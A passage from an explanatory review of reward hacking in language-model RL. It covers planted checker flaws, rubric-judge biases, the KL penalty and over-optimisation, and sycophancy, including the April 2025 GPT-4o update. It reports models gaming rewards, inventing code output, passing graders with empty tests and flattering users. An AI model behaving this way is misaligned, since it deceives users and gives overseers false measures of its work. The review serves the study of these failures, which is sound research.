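*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added a flaw to the judge without changing the policy's propensities. Models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, and a program checked their answers exactly but also gave full reward to any response containing a chosen word. Because the false-positive rate was 100% for every chosen word, any differences in results between words had to come from the policy.

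When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum properly. Accuracy still suffered because these responses earned full reward whether the answer was right or wrong, so training did little to improve the answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base finished with 64.3% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python code that it couldn't run, then made up the output.

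The model could have earned the same reward by doing the sum and adding the word "python" at the end. Neither of the two main models settled on this. Each adopted the whole style of writing that came with the word in its starting policy, where "python" came with code and "Certainly" with a helpful explanation. A person who knew about the flaw could have thought of that shortcut, but training could only choose among responses the model wrote, and those were mostly familiar ones.

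The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training. Although the checker was flawed throughout, the model's accuracy rose much as it did under a checker without the flaw. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a policy can't exploit a flaw if it never samples the outputs that trigger it.

To find out which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with three-word phrases that the OLMo3-7B model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. They trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they calculated a conditional advantage, which measures how much better or worse than average the responses containing it were at the actual arithmetic:

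$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage response $y$ would have under a faultless checker.

Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage but different starting frequencies. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model came to repeat its instructions continually, and its true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. This phrase faded, and the model reached a true reward of 0.89, about what it achieved without the flaw. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread even if they were rare at first. "Add the first" started at 5.1% and spread along with correct sums, and the true reward levelled off at 0.72.

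The growth equation doesn't explain all of this. Every response containing the phrase earned full reward, whether the sum was right or wrong, so the phrase's conditional advantage should have made no difference to how fast it grew. The likely reason it did is that all responses share one network. Training that improves the arithmetic also makes phrases that accompany correct sums more probable and those that accompany wrong sums less probable.

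"Let me verify" also competed with correct answers, which earned full reward too and were more common at the start, at roughly one response in six. Barzdukas and colleagues' result on early leads would favour correct answers. But it would also have favoured them over "reason step by", and they lost to that phrase. Repeating the instructions may be easier to learn than decimal arithmetic.

In another test, the same flaw led two models to different exploits. Egashira and colleagues set the checker to reject correct answers whenever a language-detection program classified the response as English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English words but repeated them in a way that the program didn't classify as English. Each model presumably learned the exploit it was more likely to produce by chance.

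### Exploits that accompany good work

A third experiment used a judge more like the ones developers use for open-ended writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one about health. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each response against a written list of criteria and added half a point if the response showed one planted bias. The researchers recorded the criteria score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the bonus began to rise without a matching improvement in quality.

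They planted four biases: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each bias with two sets of prompts, for a total of eight runs. The policy exploited the bias in six of them, starting at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

The order depended on how strongly the biased feature was associated with real success. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, by dividing the odds that a successful response showed the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio of 0.5 means its odds were half as high among successful responses.

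| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of prompts, the biases with higher odds ratios took hold sooner. This fits the growth equation well. A response's total reward was its quality score plus the bonus, so if a feature tended to appear in good responses, the reward for responses with that feature started out further above the average. Changing the size of the bonus did not change the order in which the biases took hold.

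This might help to explain why language models pick up exploits that pass for good work. A warm closing line or a tidy explanation often accompanies a decent answer, so ordinary training favours it even before the policy gains anything from the judge's weakness. Self-praise is just as human a way to win approval, but it came last on both sets of prompts. On these tasks, responses containing self-praise tended to be worse, so the habit counted against them early in training.

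Six runs cannot separate this effect from rarity. The two biases the policy never exploited were the warm closing phrases on the instruction prompts and the three-part format on the health prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare on those prompts for the policy to discover in time, which would be an effect of propensity.

Once the policy had discovered a bias, how fast the bias spread seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the particular words every time, the warm phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the three-part format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly after its onset than the other features.

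### From planted flaws to RLHF

These experiments support the claim that the starting policy strongly influences which exploit comes first. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude that the policy's prior determines whether it finds an exploitable error. They also point out that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models may not be typical, since one of them improved greatly at maths even when its rewards were random. No mathematical theory yet covers errors that a policy can learn to trigger under GRPO, so the growth equation remains a simplified model that treats patterns as separate.

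Planting the exploits limits what Lyu and colleagues' results can show. Their policy needed fine-tuning before it could find any exploit, and the exposures that led to exploitation were about 70 times higher than natural exposures could have been. The experiment shows that exposure ranks exploits that the policy already produces fairly often. A prediction about RLHF would also require knowing how often flattery or overconfidence occurs in the starting policies that companies use, which the experiment doesn't show.

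At least one natural exploit was common enough at the start for the policy to find it. Before reward training, Ziegler and colleagues' summariser already copied the opening words of its source at rates in or above the range of doses that Lyu and colleagues used. During training, copying increased more on news articles than on the other summarisation task. It had also been more common on news articles beforehand, but the two tasks differed in other ways too.

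Reward models in RLHF also differ from the judges in these experiments. Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted or rejected whole answers, so each fake had a clear false-positive rate. A reward model gives every answer a score, and may score a slightly more confident answer slightly higher. The growth equation still applies because it uses only average rewards, but exposure as defined here does not carry over directly. Small increases in reward also let a policy move step by step towards text it would never have written at the start, so a low propensity may matter less in RLHF than in these runs.

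The prediction could also be less reliable for larger models. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, "Certainly" again kept accuracy low and "python" made it collapse, so the basic result isn't confined to very small models. But a more capable policy can write more kinds of text, and Lyu and colleagues warn that it may find exploits outside their 14 families. Longer training also produces rarer behaviour. A pattern that occurs once in a million responses would probably never appear in one of their runs, but it would appear about 100 times in a run of 100 million responses.

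## How the KL penalty keeps exploits close to human text

If a long training run happens to sample a rare behaviour that the judge overrates, the growth equation predicts that the behaviour will spread. The KL penalty counteracts that spread, especially for gibberish, because gibberish is far rarer than flattery in a model of human text.

### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

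$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. With natural logarithms the unit of drift is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The objective can be rearranged as

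$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When two answers $a$ and $b$ compete, $Z$ cancels:

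$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model overrates a 50-token gibberish answer, and each of its tokens is 2 nats less likely than the corresponding token in a flattering answer. The gibberish starts out 100 nats less likely overall, which makes it about 10^43 times rarer. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra unit of reward adds 10 nats, so the gibberish needs 10 more units of reward than the flattery to become equally likely. On the scale that reward models use, a 10-unit difference corresponds to raters choosing the gibberish about 22,000 times for every time they choose the flattery.

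Flattery incurs a much smaller penalty. If opening with praise makes an answer 3 nats less likely than a plain one, an extra 0.3 units of reward offset the penalty. A reward model would score the flattering answer that much higher if 57% of raters preferred it. The penalty depends only on how unlikely an answer is, so it does little to discourage a bad answer that people often write.

The example assumes that only one string exploits the reward model. If 10^20 equally unlikely strings received the same score, their combined probability would start only 54 nats behind, and 5.4 units would be enough.

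If the reward can only range from 0 to 1, the formula also limits how much more likely any answer can become. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can make an answer at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Halving $\beta$ raises that limit to about 485 million times, so a modest change in the penalty can allow much rarer exploits to become common.

### The Bayesian reading

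In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ acts as evidence about which texts are good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In this view, training updates a model of human text using the judge's scores.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy doesn't depend on the prior. It writes only the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. If the reward is flawed, the highest-scoring text could be gibberish.

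The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real runs stop well before reaching it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little help in choosing $\beta$ and doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

A bell curve would produce that shape. If the rewards of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy raises the average by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and drifts by $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats, so

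$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Two nats of drift then raise the proxy reward by two standard deviations, and it takes eight nats to raise it by four. The true reward may not rise with it.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy drifts. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

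They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-n sampling peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain has gone, and reinforcement learning peaks at about 37% of it. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and still held at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward fell more gently.

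Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given distance from the original model, but its true reward at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping the run early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

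In this setup, the large reward model's score served as the ground truth. A flattering answer that would have deceived human raters could therefore count as a real improvement, and the curves show only how policies exploit differences between the two reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Policies with a small KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length, which is easy to exploit without moving far from ordinary text.

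More recent work estimates how far a policy can usefully drift. In a mathematical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further drift brings no more true reward and risks losing some. The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward followed the predicted curve closely. By this rule, 500 times as much data only about doubles the useful budget.

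On the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact form is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They used best-of-n sampling and applied the formula for $\pi^*$ directly to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their older skills.

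Four training methods were compared on the science questions to find the reason. The two that trained on the policy's own answers drifted less in KL, whether or not they also made wrong answers less likely, than the two that trained on text from outside the policy.

The mathematics is simplest when the judge only accepts or rejects answers. Removing the rejected answers and keeping the accepted ones in their original proportions gives a policy that always earns the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all policies that always earn it, this one is closest in KL to the starting policy. If the judge accepted 20% of answers at first, the KL divergence between the two is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the closest such policy that the network can represent. The optimum under the KL penalty approaches the same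 policy as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

In this ideal case, training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of a correct answer and a gibberish string that completely fools the judge, because both earn full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues' result implies that plain gradient training would even widen the correct answer's early lead.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why models forget and did not test exploits. Their proof assumes that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its policies. The policies a neural network can represent may not form such a set. When a reward model gives graded scores, a policy can also keep drifting in small steps. On a problem the policy can hardly ever solve, the closest policy that earns the reward may be one that cheats.

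*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the recent GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 models dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

The researchers' own results suggest that the choice should depend on the judge. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on school-level maths problems, with rewards either from rules that checked the answer and its format or from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each policy really solved.

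| Policy | Judge | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Rules | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Rules | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Language model | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Language model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rules as judge, the penalty brought no improvement and lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points. With the language model as judge, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems when trained without the penalty. The tricks that fooled this judge included excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Only the smaller policy's figures are averaged over several runs, so the larger policy's result, which shows the largest contrast in the table, needs repeating.

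Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies against a reward model trained on another language model's preferences. For a policy with 3 billion parameters, the KL penalty raised the share of answers judged better than a reference answer from 44.2% to 52.8%. They used early stopping in all these runs, so the penalty brought an improvement that early stopping alone did not. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding, but supports their warning that the finding might depend on the training settings.

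### When a rare answer earns an enormous reward

The gibberish in the worked example needed 10 extra units of reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if some answers receive thousands or millions. The outcome depends on how quickly high scores become rare among the starting policy's answers. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, their frequency falls at least exponentially as the score rises, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly than any exponential.

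The penalty can fail completely when the reward distribution has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget by very occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring answer.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least one unit to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million also adds at least one unit, but requires only about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of a score above $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require about 1 nat.

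This argument does not require the high-scoring answer to resemble human text. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and the true quality is not, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while its average quality is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases the optimal policy's quality without limit. They doubt that quality and error are independent in practice.

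The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the starting policy, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, meet the theorem's condition. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were close to a bell curve. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were too, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify.

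They also used an automated search to find token strings that the larger reward model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but its log-probability was about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 units of reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its own scores.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be about 70 times the gain.

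For these two reward models, the penalty for producing the known gibberish should far exceed the reward gained. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out that others score much higher. Light tails also aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' policies lost true reward because the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be worse.

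### Simple behaviour that the model cannot rule out

The penalty measures distance from a model's predictions of human text, which can differ from what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a strong optimiser can exploit this difference. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out everything that people would never do, so it gives many of these behaviours some probability. Simple ones should be especially hard for it to rule out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of these behaviours earn reward.

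Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always does it has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the model, although its divergence from the people the model imitates is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. Once something unprecedented happens, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the predictor that depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. No real language model is such a predictor, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

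They used the Mixtral base model to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained policy wrote the teacher's lines, the unmodified model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive a sentiment classifier found each student reply. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. When the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They therefore set a hard limit on the KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

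The policies learned to produce empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply often was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty lines use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit in one conversation. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added very little. The gibberish in the worked example, by contrast, adds 2 nats with every token. A KL limit is much less effective against behaviour that a language model readily continues once it has begun.

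For the same reason, a low average KL per token can be misleading. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the limit on total KL, the share of empty lines stayed about the same under a 10-nat limit and rose under a 20-nat limit. They advise developers to track total KL.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy make an event certain if the model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing while a student apologises for bothering them. If they are right, the policy differed more from real human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above those of the 20-nat policies in 88.7% of comparisons.

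The experiment was small, with three policies at each limit after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. It also shows a kind of exploit that is neither gibberish nor flattery. A human teacher could stay silent too, but here silence earned reward through a quirk of the classifier, without persuading anyone.

### The cost of a strong penalty

A stronger penalty blocks more exploits, but it also blocks useful behaviour that the starting policy rarely produces. In the coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the grader accepted any program that supplied its own test function, provided the function ran without an error, so a program with an empty test received the same reward as a correct solution. A strong penalty eliminated hacking, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

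Under the prompt used in training, the untrained model solved 38.0% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.4% without a penalty, but only to 40.7% with one.

These figures leave it uncertain how much the penalty reduces accuracy. The accuracy of the unpenalised runs varied by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the average gain of 7.4. When the prompt contained no system message, unpenalised training did not improve accuracy. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.05 in one place and describes it as increased in another, so its exact strength is unclear.

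The researchers kept most of the gain by applying the penalty more selectively. They trained the policy under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, but penalised drift only in its answers to prompts without a system message. Under the training prompt, accuracy reached 44.2% and the hacking rate was 0.2%. Penalty weights between 0.01 and 1 all kept hacking at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that explicitly asked for the hack. Larger weights reduced accuracy.

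It is surprising that this worked under the training prompt, where nothing directly penalised the hack. The researchers hypothesise that the penalty made hacking less likely under every prompt, so the policy rarely sampled it and training had few chances to reinforce it. If so, the penalty worked mainly by keeping hacks rare during training, and did not have to outweigh the reward for hacking.

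## Flattery and confident tone

Flattery and a confident tone are common in human text, so the KL penalty does little to discourage them, and people tend to approve of both. Either can become an exploit if the starting policy sometimes produces it, raters favour it, the reward model learns to score it highly, and optimisation then makes it more frequent.

### Where models could learn to flatter

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants tended to give warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to like it. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered their accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user said they were unsure. When users doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

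Human text contains many examples of flattery that a model can learn from. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that pretrained models agree with users' stated opinions, and suggested that they learn this from online discussions between people with similar views, as on Reddit. A model that predicts such discussions well should give a high probability to a comment that agrees with the previous one. However, it is disputed whether pretrained models flatter people, and the evidence about raters is clearer.

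### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. Then they fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

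Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows feature $i$ more strongly, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters cared about the feature. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature made a difference of at most about 6 percentage points to the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

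This analysis did not separate flattery from agreeing with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They compared three datasets. In hh-rlhf, paid workers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

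| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general.

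The large figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the table is only suggestive.

### From raters to reward models

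Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one, and kept the answer that scored highest. The reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

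Similarly, crowd workers usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's misconceptions, so when they preferred a sycophantic answer, it was probably because it sounded convincing, not because it pleased them. The sycophantic answers were also unusually polished, since they had been selected from thousands for their high scores.

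Newer reward models are still biased toward agreeing with the user. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models now favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's activations that best tracked agreement, but this also made the model less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. That makes sense if preference data mostly reward agreement when the user is right.

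### When optimisation amplifies flattery

Even a reward model that favours flattery does not always make a policy more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out the condition for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. The optimal policy's rate of agreement differs from $p$ by

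$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

So agreement becomes more frequent exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Both are averages over the starting policy's answers, weighted by how often it writes them. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change tiny if the starting policy almost always corrects the user or agrees. When the penalty is strong, the change is roughly $p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)/\beta$, where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. The growth equation gives the same product for a policy with two patterns.

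A slight bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose 52.5% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that initially agreed half the time should end up agreeing 73% of the time, while one that initially agreed 1% of the time should reach only 2.7%.

With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers dominate the averages. A few flattering answers with very high scores can then make flattery more common, even if flattery scores lower than correction on average.

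The relevant rater bias is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so counting wins can mislead. Suppose agreement gets 55% of the votes against nine out of ten corrections, but only 5% against the tenth, an excellent correction. Agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.11, so the reward slightly favours correction.

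To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-n sampling, larger values of $n$ made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

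This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's error, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But biased feedback and repeated errors both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model could have discouraged flattery more strongly. It consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers.

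The same process can occur without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set had the judge reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against 20 such judges, and against 20 others whose instructions favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses and the second in 36.9%. The gap was small but had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

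### The GPT-4o update

The ChatGPT update that praised the joke business plan was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. These users were rating answers to their own prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, to limit the damage quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much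 on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but it was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users liked the model.

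The episode is strong evidence that changes after pretraining can make an assistant much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the clicks caused the increase, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI initially judged that each change might have contributed.

More recent assistants vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement to 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message increased the rate in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for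 GPT-4o Mini. Some models almost never agreed inappropriately, so training on human text and human preferences evidently doesn't have to produce a high rate.

### Confident tone

Confidence probably comes from human text in much the same way. Textbooks, encyclopedias and forum answers mostly state things without hedging, and people who don't know the answer to a question tend not to reply. A model that imitates this text will often sound sure when it is wrong.

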